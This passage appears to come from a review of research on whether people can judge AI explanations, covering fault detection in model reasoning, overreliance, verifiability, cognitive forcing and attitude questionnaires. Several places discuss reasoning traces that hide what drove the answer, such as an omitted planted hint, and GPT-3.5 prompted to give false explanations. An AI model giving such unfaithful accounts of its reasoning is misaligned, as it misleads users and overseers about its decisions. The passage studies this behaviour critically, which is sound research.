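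The best format also varied with what people thought they knew. Before each answer appeared, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Among those who couldn't solve it, accuracy was 58.9% with traces, 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 46.7% with the answer alone. Among those who thought they might, accuracy was highest with two-sided explanations, at 64.0%, compared with 61.7% with traces. Those who said they knew the solution were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone but only 61.5% with two-sided explanations. Perhaps some of them abandoned a correct judgement after reading the opposing arguments. But each figure comes from only part of an already small group.

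### Finding faults in the reasoning

Readers might do better if asked to look for faults in the text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a single case, with a picture and short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The workers answered the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?", then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar judgements.

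The researchers took reasoning that they had checked for faults and damaged some of it in one of three ways. They removed a step that the verdict depended on and hid the gap, rewrote a step so that it contradicted another, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. For the d′ values below, H is the share of readers who reported an error in the damaged version, and F is the share who reported one in the undamaged version.

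| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 15.5% | | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People can therefore find faults in fluent text, but they find contradictions and invented details much more easily than gaps. A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, or an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to notice a missing step she has to think of something that isn't on the page. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may also have noticed the gap but thought the step too obvious to state.

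This matters for faithfulness because the reasoning traces described earlier were unfaithful mostly in what they omitted, which was the professor's hint or the applicant's religion. Readers should find these omissions even harder to notice, because they need not leave a gap in the argument. For example, an explanation that a loan was refused because of debts is complete without any mention of religion.

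The verdict also affected how people judged the reasoning. The researchers counted a verdict as "right" if it matched the consensus of the people who labelled their set of moral scenarios.

| Reasoning | Reported an error after a right verdict | Reported an error after a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 4% | 27% |
| Step removed | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction added | 55% | 82% |
| Detail invented | 51% | 78% |

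Readers reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was wrong, even in reasoning the researchers had judged sound. For contradictions, sensitivity (d′) was 1.88 with a right verdict and 1.53 with a wrong one, while response bias (c) fell from 0.81 to −0.15, where a positive value means reluctance to report an error. The verdict mostly changed how willing people were to report errors. Some readers who reported errors in supposedly sound reasoning may have been right, since an argument for a verdict most people reject presumably contains a mistake. A clerk who agrees with a refusal may similarly miss a contradiction in the reasons given for it that she would have caught if she had disagreed.

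Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, using phrases such as "it is evident that" or "might". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged versions, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes readers scrutinise reasoning less. However, these percentages must include undamaged reasoning, because the damaged versions alone averaged about 58%. Some of the fall could therefore come from fewer false reports, in which case a confident tone would make people less inclined to report errors without making them worse at spotting them.

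People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as those who read undamaged reasoning. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often this happened. When steps had been removed from the reasoning, one passage gives 27.5% as the share of readers who missed the error and still gave a high rating for agreement or trust, while another gives 42% after correct verdicts and 35% after wrong ones.

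The participants in this experiment judged only whether the reasoning was sound. Neither they nor the researchers assessed whether the model had reached its verdict that way.

### Language models as readers

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's reasoning, and the same arithmetic applies when the reader is a model. Park and colleagues gave a model the same reasoning with three different instructions. The first asked only whether there was an error, as in the test with human participants. The second defined the three kinds of fault, and the third also told the model to check for a missing premise.

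| Instruction | Missing steps found | False reports in undamaged reasoning | d′ for missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for any error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Definitions of the three faults | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Definitions, and check for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

The definitions made the model much better at finding missing steps. The extra instruction made it find more of them, but mainly by making it more likely to report an error whether or not there was one. Someone who looked only at the second column would wrongly prefer the instruction to the definitions. Park and colleagues did not give human readers the definitions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would improve as much.

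### Rating one explanation or comparing several

A loan applicant receives one explanation and has nothing to compare it with. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, tested whether this matters. Ninety-nine people imagined they were reporters using an AI assistant to choose headlines, and read suggestions from GPT-3.5 in 11 styles. In some styles, the model explained its choice before or after giving the headline. In others, the researchers had told it to give a false explanation.

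When people rated responses one at a time, the style made no significant difference to whether they thought the response made sense, found it useful or trusted the assistant (p = 0.60 for trust). Average ratings were close to 4 out of 5. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed the false explanations significantly lower than the ordinary ones. But they still ranked the false explanations above a response that claimed to come from deep thought but gave no reasons, similar to the empty reasons in the copying-machine experiment.

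Sharma and colleagues suggest that people can identify misleading replies when they have others to compare but are poor at catching deception in a single one. The first claim goes further than the evidence, because nobody asked participants which explanations were false, and the false ones may just have been less relevant or less well written. In one version, for example, the model had to explain its headline using randomly chosen examples. The second claim is plausible, although a non-significant difference among 99 people doesn't prove that the ratings were equal.

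The researchers also assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful, which they acknowledge as a limitation. An ordinary explanation might have been as untrue as one the model was told to invent. Because participants rated the response and the assistant, the study shows how much they liked explanations the researchers called false, not whether they could recognise a false explanation.

### Contradictions and sources

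Kim and colleagues tested contradictions in a setting closer to everyday use of a chatbot. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. These people treated inconsistencies as a sign that the system was unreliable, and they looked for sources to check its answers. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called "Theta", whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and with and without links to sources.

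Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. In the terms of the previous section, sources must have raised d′, because H rose and F fell. The effect of explanations on d′ depends on whether H or F rose more. When people saw either an explanation or sources, they also felt more confident in their answers and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. An explanation of a wrong answer could therefore discourage people from asking a question that would have revealed the error.

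When the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on that answer less than when they saw a consistent explanation or none. This agrees with the result for contradictions in *Critical or Compliant?*, but it depends on only three texts, out of 12 explanations for wrong answers. The contradictions arose naturally in the responses, so those three questions may also have differed in other ways, such as having wrong answers that were easier to doubt. Kim and colleagues mention a smaller fact-checking study, with 16 people per group, that also found less overreliance when explanations were inconsistent.

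In this experiment, people judged whether an answer was right. Kim and colleagues explicitly define an explanation as an account of why the answer is correct, which may differ from why the model gave it. A source can help people check whether the answer is correct, but not why the model gave it. For example, a reliable page on the Olympic Games can confirm how often Paris has hosted them, but a link to it won't show whether the model used the page.

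Users' general impression of a model's accuracy can also be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Palod and colleagues report that users in this study, who were again judging answers rather than explanations, overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Length may be part of the reason, since people prefer longer explanations. People accepted 64.5% of answers with the full trace and 58.5% with the summary, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because a different model wrote the summary and may have removed hesitations and false starts along with the extra words.

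### Asking readers how the answer was reached

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models give of their own answers, warns that a convincing explanation can hide a lack of faithfulness. As evidence, it cites two recent studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. But the paper also notes that a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation, so these studies support a warning about errors rather than one about faithfulness.

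Palod and colleagues came closer to collecting it by asking people, after each judgement, whether the AI's reasoning helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| What participants saw | Who wrote it | Said it helped them understand |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the answer | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | DeepSeek-V3 | 72.4% |
| Summary of the trace | GPT-4o-mini | 64.0% |
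| Reasoning trace | DeepSeek-R1 | 56.5% |

R1 produced all the answers. V3 wrote its arguments afterwards, using only the question and the answer, so it had no information about how R1 had worked. Yet participants most often credited V3's one-sided arguments with showing them how the model had reached its answer. They gave the lowest rating to R1's reasoning trace, the only one of the texts that R1 had written. The trace may not accurately describe R1's reasoning either, but R1 did write it before answering. Participants seem to have rated how well they could follow the text, which is much easier to judge than where it came from.

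People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. The published rates imply that the answer was right in about 55% of the first group of cases and 44% of the second, so helpfulness was at best a weak sign of a right answer. But people judged the answer before they rated the trace, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

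None of these experiments asked readers to distinguish a true account of how a model reached its answer from one that was merely plausible. A researcher could test this with the planted cues described earlier. She would run each question many times, with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. On some questions the model would give the wrong answer only with the hint, and on others it would give the same wrong answer either way. She would keep traces from both kinds of question that contain an argument for the wrong answer but don't mention the hint, and use ratings from separate readers to make the two sets equally convincing.

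Participants would then see the question, the hint and one trace, and say whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. The reruns show which reply is correct. Because every answer is wrong, participants could not work out the correct reply from knowledge of the subject. H would be the share of unaffected traces that participants called unaffected, and F the share of hint-driven traces that they called unaffected. A d′ near zero would mean that readers cannot distinguish the two kinds of trace by reading them. It might be higher, since Zaman and Srivastava found that traces can reflect some of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, and an attentive reader might notice an argument that seems forced towards a particular answer.

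## What users need in order to check an explanation

A reader who has only an explanation can judge little beyond whether it sounds right. People should therefore be better at telling good explanations from bad ones when they have something to check them against. A clerk who reads "refused because of missed payments" may know from experience whether missed payments are a sound reason to refuse a loan. She may also know something about how models go wrong, or be able to check the payment record quickly to see whether the applicant missed any payments. All of this could help her, but none of it shows directly that the model used the missed payments.

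### Knowledge of the subject

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) compared people who knew a subject with people who didn't. The researchers gave 22 doctors and 22 computer science students three tasks: telling male monarch butterflies from females, telling monarchs from a similar species, and telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They taught only the students to recognise the butterflies' sex, both groups to recognise the species, and nobody to read X-rays. This made the students the experts on the butterflies' sex and the doctors the experts on X-rays.

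For each image, participants first gave their own answer. They then saw an explanation of a model's prediction, made up of highlighted areas and a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the explanation matched the model's behaviour on similar images. The highlights covered either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and the score was very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). Finally, participants said whether they would recommend the model, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from −2 to 2. The models did not exist, but participants believed that each image came with a different model and that all the models were 97% accurate.

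The table shows how much the average recommendation rose when the highlights were in the right place instead of the wrong one, and when the score was high instead of low.

| Participants and task | Right place, with a high score | Right place, with a low score | High score, with highlights in the right place | High score, with highlights in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, taught the butterflies' sex | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
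| Doctors, not taught it | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on plausibility, which they call alignment, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong. Experts showed a significant preference for well-placed highlights in all eight tests of that preference, but no significant preference for a high score in any of the eight tests for it. These counts include the task in which both groups were experts.

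The evidence about laypeople is much weaker. Only one of the four tests of whether they preferred a high score was significant, the one with doctors looking at butterflies. Students looking at X-rays hardly responded to the score. When the highlights were in the right place, the doctors responded to the score more than the students did (0.82 against 0.32), the opposite of what one would expect from the conclusion.

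The statistics also contain some errors. The paper gives its significance threshold as 0.0001, calculated as 0.05 divided by 36 tests, but the correct result is about 0.0014. The researchers evidently used the correct figure, since they mark a p-value of 0.00077 as significant. At 0.0001, three of the eight results for experts would fail, as would the only significant result for laypeople. The paper also states that the analysis kept only laypeople who had misclassified all four images in a task. Someone guessing between two answers would do that about once in 16 attempts, yet the published averages are consistent with including 20 of the 22 doctors and all 22 students. Presumably the researchers removed only people who had classified every image correctly.

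A more basic limitation is that participants were given the faithfulness score. A student could prefer the explanation marked 0.95 without looking at the highlights. The experiment tests whether people use a faithfulness score when they are given one. It does not test whether laypeople can detect faithfulness without a score, and bank customers do not get one with their notices.

Han and colleagues describe the experts' preference as a bias, but only part of it looks like a mistake. If the score is high and the highlights fall outside the lung, the model is probably using the wrong part of the picture, and a doctor has good reason to reject it. When the score is low, the highlights give little information about the model, so their location should not matter. The doctors still rated models 1.11 points higher when these low-scoring highlights were in the right place. They treated a picture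 that agreed with their training as evidence about the model, even though the score shown beside it was low.

Medical knowledge helped less in a study of heart traces. Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, asked 44 cardiology specialists and trainees to diagnose 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs) with advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist had written an explanation for each piece of advice, and 40% of the explanations were wrong or not fully relevant. Participants rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was, and were told that an appropriate explanation had to be correct.

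Correct explanations received slightly higher ratings than faulty ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.40). People also changed their diagnoses more often when the explanation was correct, but not significantly so (p = 0.13). Cabitza and colleagues treat both differences as real in their discussion. The differences might be real, since 20 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. But all five easy cases had correct explanations, so faulty explanations appeared only with harder cases, and that could account for some of the gap.

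To spot a faulty explanation, users seem to need enough knowledge of the particular case, not just of the subject in general. The doctors in the first study responded strongly to misplaced highlights, while the ECG readers barely marked down faulty explanations. The doctors may have found the faults easier to see because Han and colleagues had chosen a relatively simple medical task and drawn highlights that were clearly right or clearly wrong. The ECG readers were less accurate on their own than the AI, so they must often have been reading explanations of traces that they could not diagnose. The trainees rated the explanations significantly higher than the specialists did, and only the trainees' trust in such systems rose significantly during the experiment.

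A cardiologist who caught every faulty ECG explanation would still have shown nothing about whether she could detect explanations that misrepresent how a model reached its decision. The faulty explanations were medically wrong, but there was no model for them to misrepresent.

### Knowledge of models

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a well-known demonstration in which explanations helped people find out what was wrong with a model. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which all the wolves were in snow and none of the huskies were. They showed 27 graduate students its predictions for ten new photographs. Eight were right, but the model took a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten of the students trusted the model before they saw LIME's explanations,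 which highlighted the snow, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as something the model might be using rose from 12 to 25.

All the students had taken a course in machine learning. People need no training to see that snow isn't part of a wolf, but they need some knowledge of models to realise that a model can be right about most photographs for a reason that will fail on the next set. The experiment had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the course contributed. It also had no sound model for comparison, so it measured only how often people accepted a bad one. The fall in that number from 10 to 3 could partly reflect a general suspicion of anything with odd highlights. The number of students who named the actual fault rose from 12 to 25, which is better evidence that the explanations helped.

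Later work by Adebayo and colleagues, who devised the randomisation test described earlier, was less encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), they showed people the predictions and saliency maps of dog-breed classifiers, including some they had deliberately damaged. People failed to identify the defective models from the maps and relied mainly on whether the predicted breeds were right. In a 2022 paper on unknown spurious correlations, Adebayo and colleagues found that explanation methods were ineffective when the user did not know in advance which irrelevant feature to look for, especially when the feature was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to an irrelevant feature when the model had not used it.

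The model's reliance on snow was an unusually easy fault to find. Snow covered a large part of the picture and was easy to name, and 12 of the 27 students had already identified it from the two wrong predictions. A loan model's reliance on an applicant's profession has none of these advantages if the explanation highlights her income instead.

Training in AI can also make people overestimate what they can learn from an explanation. In *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), 96 students on an AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of programming or AI watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots made the same moves but commented on them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the system's estimates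 of how much future reward each possible move would bring.

The AI students and the online workers both ranked the robot that gave reasons first overall. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain announcements, but they ranked the robot that showed numbers as more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to find faults, though only a small minority worked out that the robot always chose the move with the highest number. The online workers preferred the announcements to the numbers on every measure except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. One online worker explained, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

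Ehsan and colleagues call this unwarranted faith in numbers, and it was unwarranted in that nobody could have used unlabelled figures to diagnose a failure. But of the three displays, only the numbers came from the computation that chose the moves. The reasons were written by a separate language system, built to produce what a person might have said while making the same move. Both groups therefore ranked first a plausible text with a weak connection to the decision. The study recorded preferences and did not test whether anyone could identify a bad explanation, so it can't show whether the students would have been better at that. The groups also differed in more than training, since one consisted of students at a single university and the other of paid online workers.

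### Reading too much into a true explanation

An explanation can be entirely faithful to the model and still mislead its reader. A clerk who knows that income is the most important factor in the bank's model overall may wrongly conclude that a particular applicant was refused because of income.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for mistakes of this kind with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They used two simple types of model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease, so they could be certain that their explanations were faithful. Participants saw four kinds:

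- a bar chart of how important each factor was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person would change with two factors, such as weight and blood sugar
- a counterfactual, which named a change that would have reversed the prediction
- the model itself, as a diagram or an equation.

Each explanation came with two statements, which participants could mark as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them. One statement that participants could not judge from the bar chart was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The chart shows how important a factor is but not whether it raises or lowers the risk, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

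| Explanation | Right answers to the statement it settled |
|---|---|
| Map of two factors | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did much worse on statements that could not be judged from the explanations. Their best result was 39%, with counterfactuals, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but people chose it fewer than two times on average. They misread the bar chart and the map more often than the counterfactual, though they found the chart and map easiest to understand.

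People who correctly answered that a statement could not be inferred from the bar chart or the model were less confident in their answers than people who got it wrong. Xuan and colleagues take this as overconfidence among those who misread the explanations. But people who feel unsure may be more likely to choose "cannot infer", which would produce the same difference. The researchers checked this and found that less confident participants chose that answer slightly more often (1.95 times, against an average of 1.88), but the difference was not significant.

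More educated participants did better on both kinds of statement. Knowledge of machine learning had no significant effect, but only seven participants claimed even a moderate amount, so the study is weak evidence about experts. Researchers can make the same kind of mistake, as Wang and colleagues did with their overall ranking of facts about pupils.

### When an answer is cheap to check

A user doesn't need to understand a model if the explanation lets her check its answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they allow such checking. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. A large maze may take a long time to solve, but anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it crosses a wall.

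They tested the idea against 29 results from earlier studies. Their standard of success was *complementary performance*, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in only five of the 29 cases, and all five showed complementary performance. Three of the other 24 also showed it, but in those three studies people did so even when they saw only the AI's answers and its confidence.

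This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the studies' results were published. The five successful cases involved a maze and several kinds of question answering, while most of the failures involved predicting things such as crime and income, so some other difference between the tasks might explain the results.

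*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports a better test, because its experiments varied the effort needed for checking while keeping the task the same. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted route to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

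In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest, which measured 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw only the suggested exit. Their answers were also more accurate overall, so they were not just rejecting more advice, right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this result by saying that people weigh how much effort the route will save them. Checking a route through a small maze takes about as long as solving the maze, while checking one through a large maze is much less work than solving it.

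They then made the explanation harder to use by writing the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). The list contained the same information, but people overrelied on the AI more than with the highlighted route, and no less than with no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, each with about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of following them could be a few per cent. In a further experiment, they paid people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and people followed fewer wrong suggestions when paid 50 cents.

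These results weaken the view that overreliance is an unavoidable habit, but they also show that useful explanations require unusual conditions. In the mazes, every wrong answer came with a visible fault that users could check without any prior knowledge. A wrongful loan refusal shows no such fault, because nothing in the notice or the file can prove that the applicant would have repaid.

The maze also shows why Fok and Weld regard faithfulness as "largely irrelevant" to this use of explanations. Suppose the AI picked an exit at random, and a separate program then found a valid route to it. The route would be a false account of how the AI chose, but it would still prove that the exit was right. That is enough for someone who only wants the right exit, but not for a rejected applicant, who has a right to know what the lender's model used, or for an engineer who wants to know whether the model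 will work on other mazes. Fok and Weld's argument covers only individual decisions, not checks on the model itself.

A loan notice can give a clerk something to verify, such as whether a default on file belongs to the applicant. The clerk would catch errors in the data this way, but not errors in how the model weighs the data.

### Whether people read the explanation at all

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study how the form of an explanation affects trust, and found that many participants had hardly looked at the explanations. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, both before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling readers to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention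 check, 87% missed the instruction.

People probably read more than this figure suggests. The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. They had also put it in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer, so nobody had much reason to read on. Even so, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 44.8% of cases, and took only about half as long when it agreed with them as when it didn't. A clerk who already thinks an application should fail is therefore unlikely to study the reasons for refusing it, even if she and the model are making the same mistake.

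When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They switched more often when they got explanations in full sentences than when they got no explanation, but these explanations did not help everyone equally.

| Readers of full-text explanations | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | Switched when it was wrong | d′ |
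|---|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 0.11 |
| Some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 0.36 |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People with experience were harder to persuade and somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. Spillner and colleagues did not test this difference between the groups for significance, and only 74 people saw the text explanations, so the d′ values are rough. Across all kinds of explanation, people with experience were more cautious, following wrong advice less often (32.3% against 40.2%) but also right advice less often (47.1% against 51.0%).

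### Making people think first

If people skim explanations, a designer could make skimming harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 people chose ingredients to replace in a meal. Participants either gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, waited for the AI's suggestion, or saw it only if they asked. The researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing*. With these measures, participants followed wrong suggestions less often than when the suggestion and its explanation appeared straight away.

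Users gave the worst ratings to the versions of cognitive forcing that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose between designs by customer satisfaction would pick the one that let through the most mistakes. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, cognitive forcing also made people follow correct suggestions less often. Data from Spillner's team suggest one reason, since people were less likely to give up their first answer the longer they had spent on it. They may have become attached to the answer, but because they chose how long to think, they may also have had better reasons for it.

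Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos used a questionnaire to measure *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They found that, on average, cognitive forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more. It is meant to protect users from the AI's mistakes, but it may give less protection to people who are less inclined to look for them.

Making an explanation easier to check might have the opposite effect. In the medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route reduced overreliance more among people with a low need for cognition, perhaps because people who enjoy puzzles were already checking the exits. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis. Their planned test, on the largest mazes, showed no clear difference, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule one out in either direction.

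### Choosing what to show

When evidence can settle the answer, designers should show it in the form that is easiest to check, as with the highlighted route. For a factual question, this might be the sentence from a reliable source that contains the answer, with a link beside it. Any gap in the argument should be as easy to see as that route. The evidence doesn't have to accurately describe how the system reached its answer, but if it doesn't, designers should present it as support for the answer and not as the system's reasoning.

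A radiologist often can't confirm a diagnosis on the spot, but she can see when a model is using the wrong part of the picture. Highlights help her do this if tests have confirmed that they show which parts the model used. Printing the test score next to each picture is not enough, given how the doctors responded to well-placed highlights that scored near zero. The hospital should withhold highlights that fail the test.

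A loan clerk can check neither the outcome nor the model, so the notice should give her the recorded facts that the model used, to compare with the file. The bank could also ask her to record her own decision before she sees the model's. This takes time and reduces goodwill, so it makes most sense for applications where a mistake would be expensive or the model's prediction is uncertain. Two-sided explanations would make her more cautious, but probably not much better at spotting the model's mistakes. Whatever the bank chooses, it should count the errors that clerks catch and the good advice that they reject, and give little weight to how much they like the screen.

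People who build or audit models need to know what the model does across many cases. They should be able to change an input and rerun the model, and any numbers they see should have labels. They also need a list of irrelevant features to test for, since explanations are poor at revealing faults that nobody has thought of.

The rejected applicant can do almost none of this checking, so the bank or a regulator has to test the reason before she receives it. In the notice, the bank can then give the reason together with the figure on file, for example three missed payments in the past year, so that she can dispute the figure if it is wrong. The bank should also warn her not to conclude that clearing the arrears would get her the loan. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits like this, but they did not test whether doing so prevents people from misreading the explanation.

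## Measuring attitudes to computers and automated decisions

Some clerks will distrust even a carefully written notice from a bank because they fear or dislike the computer that made the decision. Researchers often call this "aversion", but they use the word to mean at least four different things.

| Kind of aversion | What a clerk might say |
|---|---|
| Fear of using computers | "I'm afraid of pressing the wrong key and losing the file." |
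| Dislike of technology | "Banks were better before all these machines." |
| Low readiness to trust machines | "I assume a new system is wrong until it proves itself." |
| Refusal of an algorithm | "A person should judge the self-employed", or "It approved that builder who defaulted, so I ignore it now." |

The clerk would still have her fear, dislike and low readiness to trust if she moved to another bank. Readiness to trust is part of the dispositional layer of trust described in the first section. Refusing an algorithm, by contrast, is a choice about one system and one task. It counts as *algorithm aversion* only if the algorithm would do at least as well as the human judgement she prefers.

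A person can have any one of these attitudes without the others. A programmer with no fear of computers may refuse to use a loan model because she knows how such models fail, while a clerk who is nervous about computers may accept every decision the model makes because she doesn't feel able to challenge it. A bank that measured only nervousness could therefore misjudge which employees will overrule the model.

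### Questionnaires about computers, robots and machines

Researchers measure the first three kinds with questionnaires. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with each statement in a list, and the researcher adds up or averages their answers. The usual measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which is normally between 0 and 1 and is higher when answers to the different statements correlate more strongly. Many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.7. A high alpha doesn't show that the questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure.

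The scales of the 1980s were written when many people had never used a computer. Loyd and Gressard's Computer Attitude Scale (1984) has separate parts for anxiety, liking and confidence, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.91. One statement is that working with a computer would make the respondent very nervous. The Computer Anxiety Rating Scale by Heinssen, Glass and Knight (1987), with an alpha of 0.87, includes an item about hesitating to use a computer for fear of making a mistake one can't correct. Both scales cover fear of using a computer, but a clerk who has typed on one all day for twenty years would show almost none of that fear and might still object to a computer deciding who gets a loan.

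The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which Nomura and colleagues published in 2006, measures something closer to dislike. Its 14 statements cover dealing with robots, their influence on society, and robots that seem to have emotions. In one, the respondent would feel uneasy in a job that involved using robots. Cronbach's alpha for the three parts ranges from about 0.65 to 0.78. Other researchers have since reworded the statements to refer to AI, which makes them more suitable for software such as a loan model.

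Affinity for technology interaction (Franke, Attig and Wessel, 2019) is how much a person likes to explore technical systems. The scale has nine statements with six possible answers each, and its alphas range from 0.83 to 0.92. People with high affinity like to examine a system in detail, while people with low affinity agree that it is enough for a system to work and that they don't care why. The scale is based on need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking discussed in the previous section. It measures interest more than trust, so an engineer with high affinity might enjoy studying the loan model and trust it less afterwards.

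Scales of *propensity to trust automation* are the closest fit for a study of advice. A typical statement is that the respondent trusts a machine until it gives her a reason not to. But "machine" is a broad word, and a respondent who is thinking of lifts and cash dispensers may feel differently about credit scoring.

### Hopes and fears about AI

For *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2020) wrote 32 statements about AI and tested them on 99 British workers. They kept 20 statements, 12 expressing hopes (alpha 0.88) and 8 expressing worries (alpha 0.83). Respondents answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers reverse the scores for worries, so a high score is favourable to AI.

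Suppose a clerk answers six of the statements, here in paraphrase.

| Statement | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial uses | Strongly agree | 5 |
| I would like to use AI in my job | Agree | 4 |
| AI is exciting | Strongly agree | 5 |
| AI is dangerous | Strongly agree | 1 |
| Organisations use AI unethically | Agree | 2 |
| AI is used for spying on people | Strongly agree | 1 |

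She scores 4.67 on the hopes and 1.33 on the worries. The low second score means that she worries a lot, which is easy to misread because this part is called the "negative" subscale. If the researcher forgot to reverse the last three answers, her average for all six would be 4.67 and she would appear to view AI very favourably. If he reversed them correctly and then averaged all six, she would get 3, the same as a colleague who ticked "neutral" every time.

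Her answers are consistent, because she can believe both that a model would do her job well and that her employer would use it to watch her. In the original survey, 86 of the 99 workers agreed that AI has many beneficial uses and 75 agreed that it threatens job security, so at least 62 agreed with both. The statement about job security is not in the final scale. Schepman and Rodway found that one general attitude could not account for all 20 statements, and they advise against an overall score. They confirmed the division into two parts in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (2022) and kept it in a ten-item version, which they tested in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2026).

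Some researchers combine people's hopes and worries about AI into one score. *Mechanisms of nurses' AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* gives each nurse a total between 20 and 100. Cronbach's alpha was 0.952 for hopes, 0.955 for worries and 0.903 for the whole scale. Combining the two sets of statements should have raised alpha if they measured the same thing. If the statements varied about equally, these figures imply that the nurses' hopes and worries were almost unrelated. A middling total could therefore belong to an indifferent nurse or to one with both strong hopes and strong worries.

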